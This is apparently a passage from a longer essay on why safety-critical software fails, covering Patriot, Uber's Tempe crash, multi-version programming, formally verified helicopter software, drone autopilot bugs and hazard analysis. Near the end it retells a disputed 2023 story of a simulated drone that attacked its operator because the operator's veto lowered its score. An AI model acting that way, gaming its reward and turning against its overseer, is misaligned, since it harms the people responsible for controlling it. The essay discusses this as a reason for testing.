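According to Hawley, an engineer at the prime contractor told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. If the engineer was right, the Army took a built-in model that suited the edge of space and used it in lower airspace.

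The Army seems to have recognised this at first. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. By Hawley's account, the Army's pride in Patriot's performance that year turned into complacency. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and his 1992 warnings to the people developing the system and its training had no effect.

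Hawley writes mostly about the crews. He argues that the Army trusted the automation naively, prepared operators badly for overseeing it, and never accepted that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. The British board of inquiry reached similar conclusions, finding that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had trained on generic threats, but not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew that shot down ZG710 had about one minute to decide. These problems help to explain why nobody caught the computer's error, but the error came from the classification criteria, and a better-trained crew would have seen the same symbol on the screen.

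Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The British finding that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado is evidence against this view, at least in that case, since a crew used to false alarms might have waited a little longer. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, so training crews to expect false alarms trades one risk for another.

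The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Ding relies partly on Hawley, who warned the Army years in advance and may be inclined to see the losses as proof that he was right. They still fit together reasonably well, since Ding explains why the model stayed wrong and Hawley explains why the people who were supposed to act as a check on it failed to do so.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

The public has investigators' conclusions about the Patriot incidents but not the records of what the computers did. A civilian accident in 2018 is much better documented. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a log of what the program did during the last ten seconds before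 the crash.

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance using laser light. The program sorted each object into one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It used the category to assign the object a likely goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The program then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (its earlier positions). It gave objects in the "other" category no goal and treated them as stationary.

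When an object's category changed, the program stopped using that object's tracking history and started over. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed speed that the person would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman in Tempe as one. The table follows the log.

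| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
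| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Radar detected the woman when the car was more than 100 metres away, and the program tracked her until the crash. But each time the program changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Whenever a category lasted long enough for the program to predict her movement, it used the goal assigned to that category and predicted that she would continue straight along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, when she was partly in the car's lane, the program planned to steer around her on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

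By 1.2 seconds before impact this plan was no longer possible, and the program registered an emergency. It then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the program was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or else the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her. When the second was up, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the program's braking limits, so the program was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

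### Late prediction and limited braking

The one-second delay probably changed the outcome less than the late prediction did. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was longer than the time left before impact. Without the delay, braking within those limits would have slowed the car from 43 miles per hour to about 35.

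With an earlier prediction, the same limits would have been enough. Suppose the program had predicted a crossing at 2.5 seconds, when it classified her as a bicycle for the second time in a row:

Speed at that moment: 44.6 mph ≈ 19.9 metres per second

Distance covered while the braking builds up (1.4 seconds): about 26 metres, with the speed falling to 15.0 metres per second

Distance covered at full braking: 15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

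The car would have stopped after about 42 metres, and the point of impact was about 48 metres away, based on the speeds in the log. That difference left only about 0.3 seconds for the computer and brakes to respond, but the program had first detected her more than three seconds earlier.

The limits on braking also mattered. Police calculated that the car could slow down at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The car also had Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's program was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, so the real system might have done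 somewhat worse. Still, the results suggest that the same car would have had a good chance of saving her if its program had followed different rules.

### What Uber's model left out

The NTSB writes that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The program had a category for pedestrians but was built on the assumption that they would cross only near crosswalks. Pedestrians were not rare on that stretch of road. The city counted 66 in one day that June, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. The median beside the crash site had brickwork that looked like a path, along with signs telling people not to cross.

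The rule about tracking history rests on the stranger assumption that an object becomes a new one when its label changes. Relabeling an object in the street does not change the object or the direction it is moving. By discarding the history, the program in effect treated the woman as a series of new objects that had each just appeared. A more accurate parameter value would not have corrected this, because the error was in the model's structure.

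The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Ladkin's way of wording requirements fits this reading. If the requirement was that the car should avoid people provided that an attentive operator was at the wheel, the program didn't break it, and the crash was an operator mistake. But the condition was itself an unsafe assumption about the world. The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on that trip. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Patriot's designers and Uber's both relied on a person who was poorly placed to correct the program.

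### How such failures appear in the records

The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. This is only weak evidence that the program ran as designed, because a program with a coding error often reports nothing either. Investigators found stronger evidence by matching the program's decisive actions to rules that Uber had chosen. The program was designed to discard the tracking history, delay for one second and slow gently at the end, and the log shows that it did all three.

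The classifications are harder to judge. If the specification required the program to recognise a pedestrian as a pedestrian, the log shows that it didn't meet that requirement for more than five seconds. The NTSB's explanation, that the design did not consider jaywalkers, explains the bad path predictions better than it explains the changing labels. The labels may have changed partly because a person pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into either the pedestrian or the bicycle category. We can therefore be confident that the prediction rules were based on a wrong model, but less confident that the classifier was.

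Uber's repairs also suggest that the model was wrong, because they changed what the program was supposed to do. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new program kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the braking build up four times as fast, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that it classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version contained other changes too, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered most. The old software should make the same wrong predictions every time it is given the same recording.

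A restart would have put Patriot's range gate back on target in 1991, but it would not have prevented these failures. The battery that shot down ZG710 would have applied the same criteria one minute after a restart as after a week of running. In Tempe, the operator had re-engaged the self-driving system 19 minutes before the crash, and none of the rules that led to the crash depended on how long the program had been running.

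A failure that persists after a restart doesn't prove that a model is wrong, since a coding error such as a reversed plus or minus sign also persists. The specification would settle the question, but Patriot's is not public, so the Tornado case depends on the board of inquiry's statement that the aircraft met the criteria programmed into the computer.

The conditions that expose a wrong model can also be so rare that a predictable failure looks like bad luck. For the Tornado, those conditions included a silent transponder and a descent towards a battery whose crew had little outside information. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the rule that discarded a pedestrian's history had presumably caused no serious harm on those trips.

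## Which tests find coding errors, and what do they miss?

Tests for coding errors check a program's output against its specification. They differ mainly in the methods used to choose inputs and work out the required output for each, and all of them miss some errors.

Researchers have published the faults of a small missile-defence program in detail, which makes it a useful example. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students independently write the program from the same specification. It receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The results determine whether it unlocks the launch of an interceptor.

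### Choosing the inputs

The most direct method is to go through the specification and write at least one test for each requirement. The students' program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that point at the end of the line and in the middle, and one of the tests would fail. But a tester can overlook the same case as the programmer, since both start from the same sentence.

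Coverage measures show which parts of a program the tests have run. One student wrote a function that set no result on one of its paths, so the program used whatever value was already in memory. A coverage report would show whether any test had taken that path, but not whether the answer was right. Another student wrote `y[i]` instead of `y[j]` in a call that passes the coordinates of three points. Any test that reaches this call covers the line, yet the fault made the program fail in only 1,297 of a million tests.

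A static analysis tool examines code without running it. It relies mostly on rules that apply to nearly every program, such as the rule that a function must set a result on every path. The compilers of 1984 didn't check for this, but many later tools do. Those tools would have no reason to flag `y[i]`, which is legal code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes Facebook's analyser INFER, which processes a change to the code in less than ten minutes. To run this fast, it proves only that the code is free of two common kinds of error, null pointer exceptions and resource leaks.

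A tester can also state a property that every correct answer must have and let a computer check it on thousands of generated inputs, without working out the right answers beforehand. For example, whether three points lie on a line can't depend on the order in which they are listed. A program that leaves out one of the two angles breaks this rule when it is given three points on a line in different orders. The generator has to be designed to produce such points, because three random points almost never line up exactly. By 2011, John Regehr's tool Csmith had used random inputs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that translate C source code into machine instructions.

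Random tests easily miss faults that rarely show. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it survives n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Knight and Leveson accepted a student's program only after it had passed 200 random tests. If those tests resembled the later million, the chance that the `y[i]` fault would survive them was

(1 − 0.001297)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

The program did pass. A 99 per cent chance of catching this fault would have taken about 3,550 tests.

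Some errors are found by running a system for a long time more than by varying its inputs. One was the 1991 Patriot clock error, which restarts kept hiding. Endurance tests run the system for longer than any crew would and keep comparing its output with the specification. They expose small timing errors that add up, memory that a program never releases, and counters that overflow. They are much less useful for faults that occur only rarely. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can measure the reliability that life-critical software needs. If a system failed once in a billion hours on average, a single test machine would have to run for about 114,000 years to see one failure.

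### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Testers can't check a million answers by hand, so they compare the program's output with that of a reference implementation. In the 1980s some engineers proposed replacing the trusted reference with a second version of the program. They would run both versions on a very large number of inputs and accept any output on which the two agreed. A related method, *N-version programming*, puts several versions into the finished system and uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. All these methods depend on separate programmers making different mistakes.

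Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. An earlier experiment had exposed the specification's ambiguities. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and sent everyone any correction of a general flaw in the specification. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs. The researchers then ran a different set of 200 acceptance tests on each program, because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

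Between May and September 1984, 15 computers ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. The standard for comparison was a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, including the launch decision, and a single difference from the gold version's results counted as a failure.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under one per cent. If the failures were independent, the chance of two or more programs failing on the same input follows from the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇:

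Chance that none fails: P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

Chance that exactly one fails: P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

Chance that two or more fail: 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would lead two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs in a million. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

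Some pairs failed together far more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3, but version 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs on which version 8 failed.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. The researchers didn't think any of the shared faults came from the specification. One of their hypotheses is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Another is that compilers and ordinary tests remove one-off slips and leave shared misconceptions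 behind.

Agreement between two programs is therefore weakest as evidence on the hard inputs, where a tester most needs it, but it is still valuable. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that an average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing two typical versions would have exposed about 98 per cent of either one's failures. The true share may be a little higher, because two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which a comparison would show. That cannot happen if only the launch decision is compared, because it has only two possible values and two wrong programs must agree.

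The experiment was limited to one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. They claimed only that using multiple versions may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is worthless. The dispute still became heated, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work.

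N-version programming used to be rare because each extra version cost about as much as the original. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap that people are now experimenting with many implementations of one specification. How much this improves reliability depends on how often the versions fail together. Twenty versions from the same language model might well share more misconceptions than those written by students at two universities did, but someone would have to measure this.

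### Proof and the HACMS helicopter

A mathematical proof covers every input, including the rare ones that random tests miss. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried such proofs on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The main aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. DARPA was mainly worried about coding errors that let an attacker take control.

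At the start, a team of professional attackers had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, in 2013 they also gained enough access to the helicopter's systems that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

The researchers then rebuilt the software around seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). Its developers had proved that the roughly 10,000 lines of C code do only what the kernel's formal specification allows. Further proofs show that a component can never gain more authority than the designers gave it, and can't read or change another component's data without permission. If the camera software is only allowed to send messages to the encryption software, the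 only things it can affect outside itself are that software's incoming messages and execution state.

Fisher and colleagues estimate that designing and coding the kernel took two person-years, and that the proof took another 11 and ran to some 480,000 lines. That is too much work to repeat for all the software on a helicopter, so the engineers put the unverified parts, such as the camera and vision software, in a sealed partition running Linux.

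In the next trial DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights inside that partition, so they could run any code there. In one test they destroyed the quadcopter's vision software in mid-flight, but after six weeks they had not broken out of the partition or disrupted either vehicle's flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft kept flying safely and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

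The rules of the trials excluded physical access and attacks on hardware, and the design was not meant to handle radio jamming. Nearly all the published evidence comes from people who funded or built the system. The evidence is still impressive, because the attackers had complete knowledge of the new software and had succeeded against the old software under similar rules.

The proof has conditions too, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The hardware must behave as its formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, although the proof doesn't cover them. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify their drivers or keep such devices out. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, so a program might learn something by measuring how long another takes. Some of these assumptions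 are about the world and can't be proved, so engineers have to check them in other ways, but a short list is much easier to check than thousands of lines of code.

The developers of seL4 warn that users may expect the kernel to have properties that the proofs don't cover. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* makes a stronger claim, that formal methods eliminate the need for debugging, which can be true only of the code and properties that someone has proved. On the helicopter, the seL4 proofs show that a bad camera can't interfere with the flight computer, but they don't show that the flight computer steers well.

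### Which coding errors turn up in drone software

Most autopilot software in use today has not been proved correct, and its faults give a fair idea of what ordinary testing misses. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that monthly scans with the static analyser Coverity found 889 defects in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, over four years ending in 2019. The paper also summarises an earlier survey of 569 autopilot bugs by Wang and colleagues. Typical faults were wrong limits on parameters, such as accepting a negative value where only a positive one makes sense, along with misused formulas, missing initial values, and mismatches between software and hardware.

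Recent testing still finds the same sorts of error. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the code, propose flaws, write tests for a flight simulator and inspect the flight logs. The models proposed 428 flaws, but 235 of them needed hardware that the simulator lacked. Of the other 193, 147 remained after the log inspection, and two human experts rejected 40 of those. Removing duplicates left 105 previously unknown flaws.

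More than half, 57, were mistakes in handling the input to a command. For example, ArduPilot accepts a negative number of repetitions for a servo movement and can turn it into a huge positive number, so the servo moves back and forth practically forever. In 11 cases the program departed from MAVLink, the message protocol that both autopilots use. These are the clearest coding errors, because the specification is public. In eight cases the program failed to apply a safeguard.

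The other 29 flaws arose because two parts of a program had different versions of the same fact. PX4 stores the height of a waypoint relative to the drone's home position. Suppose home is at 100 metres and the next waypoint is 50 metres above it, so the drone flies to 150 metres. If the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres, the drone still flies to 150 metres, but the routine that checks for arrival uses 170. The drone can reach its waypoint and circle there indefinitely without moving on to the next one.

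None of this crashes the program, so a test that only watches for crashes would pass. In another case PX4 switched its displayed mode to "hold" after a pause command and went on flying towards the next waypoint. To notice this, a tester has to know what "hold" is supposed to mean. Liang and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps, using 25 flight logs with confirmed flaws and 25 without:

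| Method of checking the logs | Flaws found (of 25) | False alarms (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told which flaw to look for | 19 | 3 |
| Language model told only to look for anomalies | 18 | 11 |
| Dronlomaly, which learns normal patterns of motion | 4 | 15 |

The specific expectation mostly reduced false alarms. Watching for unusual motion was nearly useless, probably because a drone with one of these flaws flies smoothly to the wrong place.

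The proportions of each type reflect how the team searched more than they reflect autopilots in general. The team started from the commands an operator can send, so it was bound to find many mistakes in handling them, and it left out sensor drivers and low-level flight control. Some of the 105 flaws also may not be coding errors, because many have no written specification and the language model and the experts had to infer what the programmers intended.

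### When the expected answer is wrong

One of the 105 looks more like a wrong model. If a drone strays into a no-fly zone, PX4 makes it back out the way it came. In a narrow corridor between two zones, the drone can back into the zone behind it, where PX4 sends it forward again, and it may go back and forth until the operator takes over. A test based on the rule "after entering a no-fly zone, back out" would pass at both boundaries, even though the rule works only if the space behind the drone is free.

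Smith points out that a proof can't show whether the model fits the world. The same is true of every method in this section that takes the expected answer from the specification. More requirement tests, a stricter reference program or a complete proof would only give stronger evidence that the drone follows the rule.

The computer scientist David Parnas opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to stop nuclear missiles in flight. He resigned from its advisory panel on battle-management computing in June 1985, after more than eight years of work on software for military aircraft. One of his arguments, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), is that programmers can't write fire-control software without assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy can change both on the day of battle. The specification might therefore be wrong from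 the start, and no proof would reveal the error.

Engineers normally find such mistakes through use. Parnas writes that even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then flights that closely approximate battle, and bugs still turn up in combat. Programmers then correct the bugs in the field, sometimes travelling to a ship by helicopter to do so. Nobody could realistically test a defence against a nuclear attack beforehand, and the attack would be over before anyone could correct a program. He concludes that nobody could ever have much confidence in the system.

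Part of his argument is out of date. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and he found it inconceivable that anyone could prove even a small portion of the missile-defence software correct. The seL4 proof covers a kernel at least 20 times as long. A defender of the project could also reply that engineers can test much of such a system piece by piece, by firing single interceptors at target missiles and simulating the rest. This is a reasonable answer for coding errors in individual pieces, but a weaker one for errors that appear only when all the pieces work together under attack. It doesn't help with decoys nobody has seen, because the people who build the targets and the simulator have to guess what those decoys look like.

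Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles in its second war than in its first, which is closer to what Parnas would have predicted. The software he was advising on would have had to work in its first battle.

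## Which tests find a wrong model?

A test for a wrong model has to take its expected answer from outside the specification, such as from measurements, users, or somebody who questions the assumptions. Often the missing knowledge already exists within the project. Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, was supposed to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018) that unfolding the legs also produced false signals from these sensors. This was normal behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the program shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. A test written from those requirements would have passed, but an engineer who had seen the sensor readings as the legs unfolded could have suggested a test that exposed the problem.

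Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 student programs with Knight, wrote in a 2020 column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The Patriot clock error of 1991 is an exception, but the 2003 shootdown of the Tornado and the Tempe crash both fit her claim.

### Testing each assumption at its edge

The cheapest method is to write down each assumption as a statement that an observation could contradict. Testers then look for the point at which it stops being true and try the system on both sides. The known failures of Patriot, Uber's car and the PX4 drone autopilot suggest the following trials:

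| Assumption | Where it stops being true | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft answer an electronic challenge | A transponder loses power | Fly an aircraft towards the battery with its transponder off and the launchers disabled |
| Crews restart the computer every few hours | A battery guards one place for days | Leave the computer running for a week |
| A missile comes down on a smooth path | The missile breaks up | Use targets that tumble and shed pieces |
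| An object keeps its category | A person pushes a bicycle | Move a dummy with a bicycle across the car's path |
| The space behind a drone is free | Two no-fly zones lie close together | Fly into one zone from the corridor between them |

Testers can find some edge cases on a map. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. The pilots lost their navigation computers, fuel information and much of their communications, and followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii in clear weather. Rebecca Slayton, a historian of computing in missile defence, describes the incident in *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. Wood (2023) suggests in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that some of the code couldn't handle the jump in time. That may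 have been a coding error or a wrong model, but a simulated flight across the line would probably have exposed either.

The method's weakness is that people list only the assumptions they notice. Leveson and Thomas mention a car-rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as parked cars do on a ferry. Rental cars blocked the state's ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Regular ferry passengers might have foreseen the problem, so it helps to show the list to users.

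But developers may consult the wrong users. For *Machine Failing*, Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, who had worked at RCA on Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system. Jaffe had favoured an indicator showing how fast a target was changing altitude. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as the limited space on the display, and his supervisor said the Navy had never asked for it. According to Jaffe, the Navy's advice came from senior officers on the project who had no operational experience with such systems. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was climbing, after crew members reported that it was descending. The indicator might have helped them, though they were also under many other pressures that day.

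### Replaying recorded data

A recording of real sensor data contains whatever was in front of the sensors, including things the designers never considered. Testers run the program on the recording and compare its output with independent evidence of what was there, such as flight plans or data from the aircraft's own recorders.

This method could probably have exposed Patriot's broad missile criteria before the 2003 war without putting anybody at risk. Testers could have recorded the radar returns from a few weeks of friendly traffic near an air base, deleted the transponder replies, and run the remaining data through the classification program. If the program then labelled an aircraft an anti-radiation missile, only a working transponder had kept it from looking like a target.

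Testers have to record the data before the built-in model filters it. Patriot's computer ignored echoes from outside the range gate, so a recording of its tracks alone would have omitted a missile that had left the gate.

A recording also becomes unrealistic once the new program acts differently from the old one. In Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, the data still came from a car that hadn't braked, even after the new program had begun to brake. The replay could show when the new program would first react, but Uber would have needed a simulation or a test-track trial to find out what would have happened next.

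### Trials with an opponent who can improvise

In a scripted trial, the planners usually know what kinds of target the program can recognise, and they may unintentionally choose those. An opponent who is free to improvise gets only an objective, such as reaching the airfield, and may use any means the safety rules allow. The attackers in DARPA's helicopter trials worked in much this way, although they were looking mainly for coding errors. When such an opponent succeeds, testers can work out which assumption was wrong and repeat the trick under controlled conditions.

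Wood describes a proposal by Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College to put a robotic system deliberately in a situation for which it is badly organised or equipped, and let it explore other ways of fighting. They meant this as a benchmark of progress in autonomous weapons, but it could also reveal what the designers had taken for granted. Wood connects the proposal with a story that spread in June 2023, in which a US Air Force drone attacked its own operator in a simulation. The Air Force said that no such simulation had taken place, and the officer who told the story said he had meant a thought experiment. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying air defences, and the operator's veto lowered its score. The program did what its scoring rule rewarded, so a check against the specification would have found nothing wrong. Wood responds to the alarm over the story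 by saying that tests exist to find such behaviour before anyone deploys the weapon.

Organisations have reasons to avoid trials they might fail. According to a Newsweek investigation of the Aegis sea trials, quoted in *Machine Failing*, the Navy feared that Congress would stop funding the programme if the trials went badly. Wood argues that punishing developers for failed tests leads teams to reveal fewer errors without making fewer. He is worried mostly about public outcry, but budget pressure could easily have the same effect.

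### Watching the assumptions in service

Some assumptions turn out to be wrong only after a system enters service. Crews can watch its residuals for a persistent error, but a residual exists only for an object that the program is already tracking. It therefore also helps to count events that should be rare if the model is right, such as echoes that match no track, friendly aircraft that don't answer a challenge, and tracks labelled as missiles that the computer later relabels as aircraft. If Patriot's computer had relabelled other aircraft in this way before the loss of the Tornado, a log of those tracks would have given a warning.

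A badly chosen check can give false reassurance. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that a Rapier missile unit regularly checked the transponders of departing aircraft and logged no fault on the Tornado. Yet the aircraft apparently answered no challenge on that flight. A log that contains only faults doesn't show whether an aircraft replied or was never challenged. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete a positive challenge and reply after take-off. He also wanted the cockpit warning to cover every way the equipment could fail.

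People still have to fix the problems that monitoring finds. According to McCarthy, the encrypted transponder mode had performed poorly in training exercises, but this had not led to a robust fix. The program itself can respond when an assumption fails, for example by requiring an operator to approve each launch, but waiting for approval could be fatal in a real missile attack.

### A hazard analysis of an air-defence battery

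People can also look for wrong assumptions on paper, before anyone fires a missile. Leveson developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and doesn't assume that some component must have broken. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. They consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

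- Nobody gives it when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess its ballistic missile defences. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, demonstrate it on a fictional interceptor system. The system has a fire control computer and a launch station, which rejects all launch instructions until the computer sends it a "fire enable" command. In the standard wording for unsafe commands, which Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, illustrates with a car that shifts into park while moving, the example runs like this:

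Hazard: the system launches an interceptor inadvertently.

Unsafe command: the fire control computer provides "fire enable" while there is no threat to engage.

Specified rule: the computer sends "fire enable" if an operator enters "weapons free" and at least one track is active.

The rule seems safe, but the analysts had trouble telling from the specification what made a track active. They interviewed the developers and learned that the operators choose the criteria. The software can mark a track inactive after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. An operator can switch off all three options, which leaves old tracks active indefinitely. If somebody then enters "weapons free" by mistake, the computer immediately sends "fire enable", even if the sky is empty. That alone doesn't launch an interceptor, but it removes one of the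 barriers to a launch.

Every component in this example works as intended. Tests of the specified rule would pass too, because the computer sends the command when a track is active and withholds it when none is. The mistake is assuming that an active track always corresponds to a threat still in flight. Thomas turns unsafe commands into requirements of the form "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". Pereira and colleagues don't write out the requirement for this case, but it would be that the fire control computer shall not provide "fire enable" when no tracked object is still a threat. Preventing operators from switching off all three options would help meet it. A tester could confirm the fault on a bench by switching all three off, leaving an old track in memory and entering "weapons free".

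Pereira and colleagues point out that the analysis ends when analysts have examined every command on the diagram. Having a definite end is an advantage, but the analysis can be only as complete as the diagram. If a diagram of a Patriot battery left out the other Patriots nearby, analysts would have no reason to ask about false tracks caused by those batteries' radars. At Thule, analysts using STPA would have asked what besides missiles could make the computer report an attack, but they would still have had to think of the moon as a possible cause.

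According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found everything that older methods found, plus many more scenarios. They are its leading advocates, and finding more scenarios may not mean finding more real faults. Their better evidence is that in some comparisons there had been an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

McCarthy applied a related method for accident investigation to the Tornado. One of his requirements is that crews have another way to identify aircraft if the main one fails. The requirement is sensible, but he already had the official findings, so his analysis doesn't show that anyone would have written it before the war.

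### How a simulator can hide the fault

Simulators let testers run thousands of engagements that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage. But a simulator that shares the designers' wrong assumptions won't expose them. If its builders also assume that a Scud comes down on a smooth path, the simulated Scud will appear where the program predicts, however many times the test is run.

To check a simulator, testers fly a real target, record its path and the conditions, run the simulator under the same conditions, and compare the two paths. They should set some flights aside for this comparison, because a simulator adjusted to fit a set of flights will naturally match them. They also need to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. Patriot's warhead had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a Scud, so a simulator that misplaced the target by 20 metres couldn't show whether the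 warhead would destroy it. That simulator might still be good enough for testing whether the target stays inside a range gate about 275 metres deep. A good match validates the simulator only for the kinds of target and conditions that the testers measured.

The comparison can miss a detail that nobody thought to measure. The *STPA Handbook* describes a certified flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches slightly nose-down as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to, so a study of braking in the simulator would have given the wrong answer.

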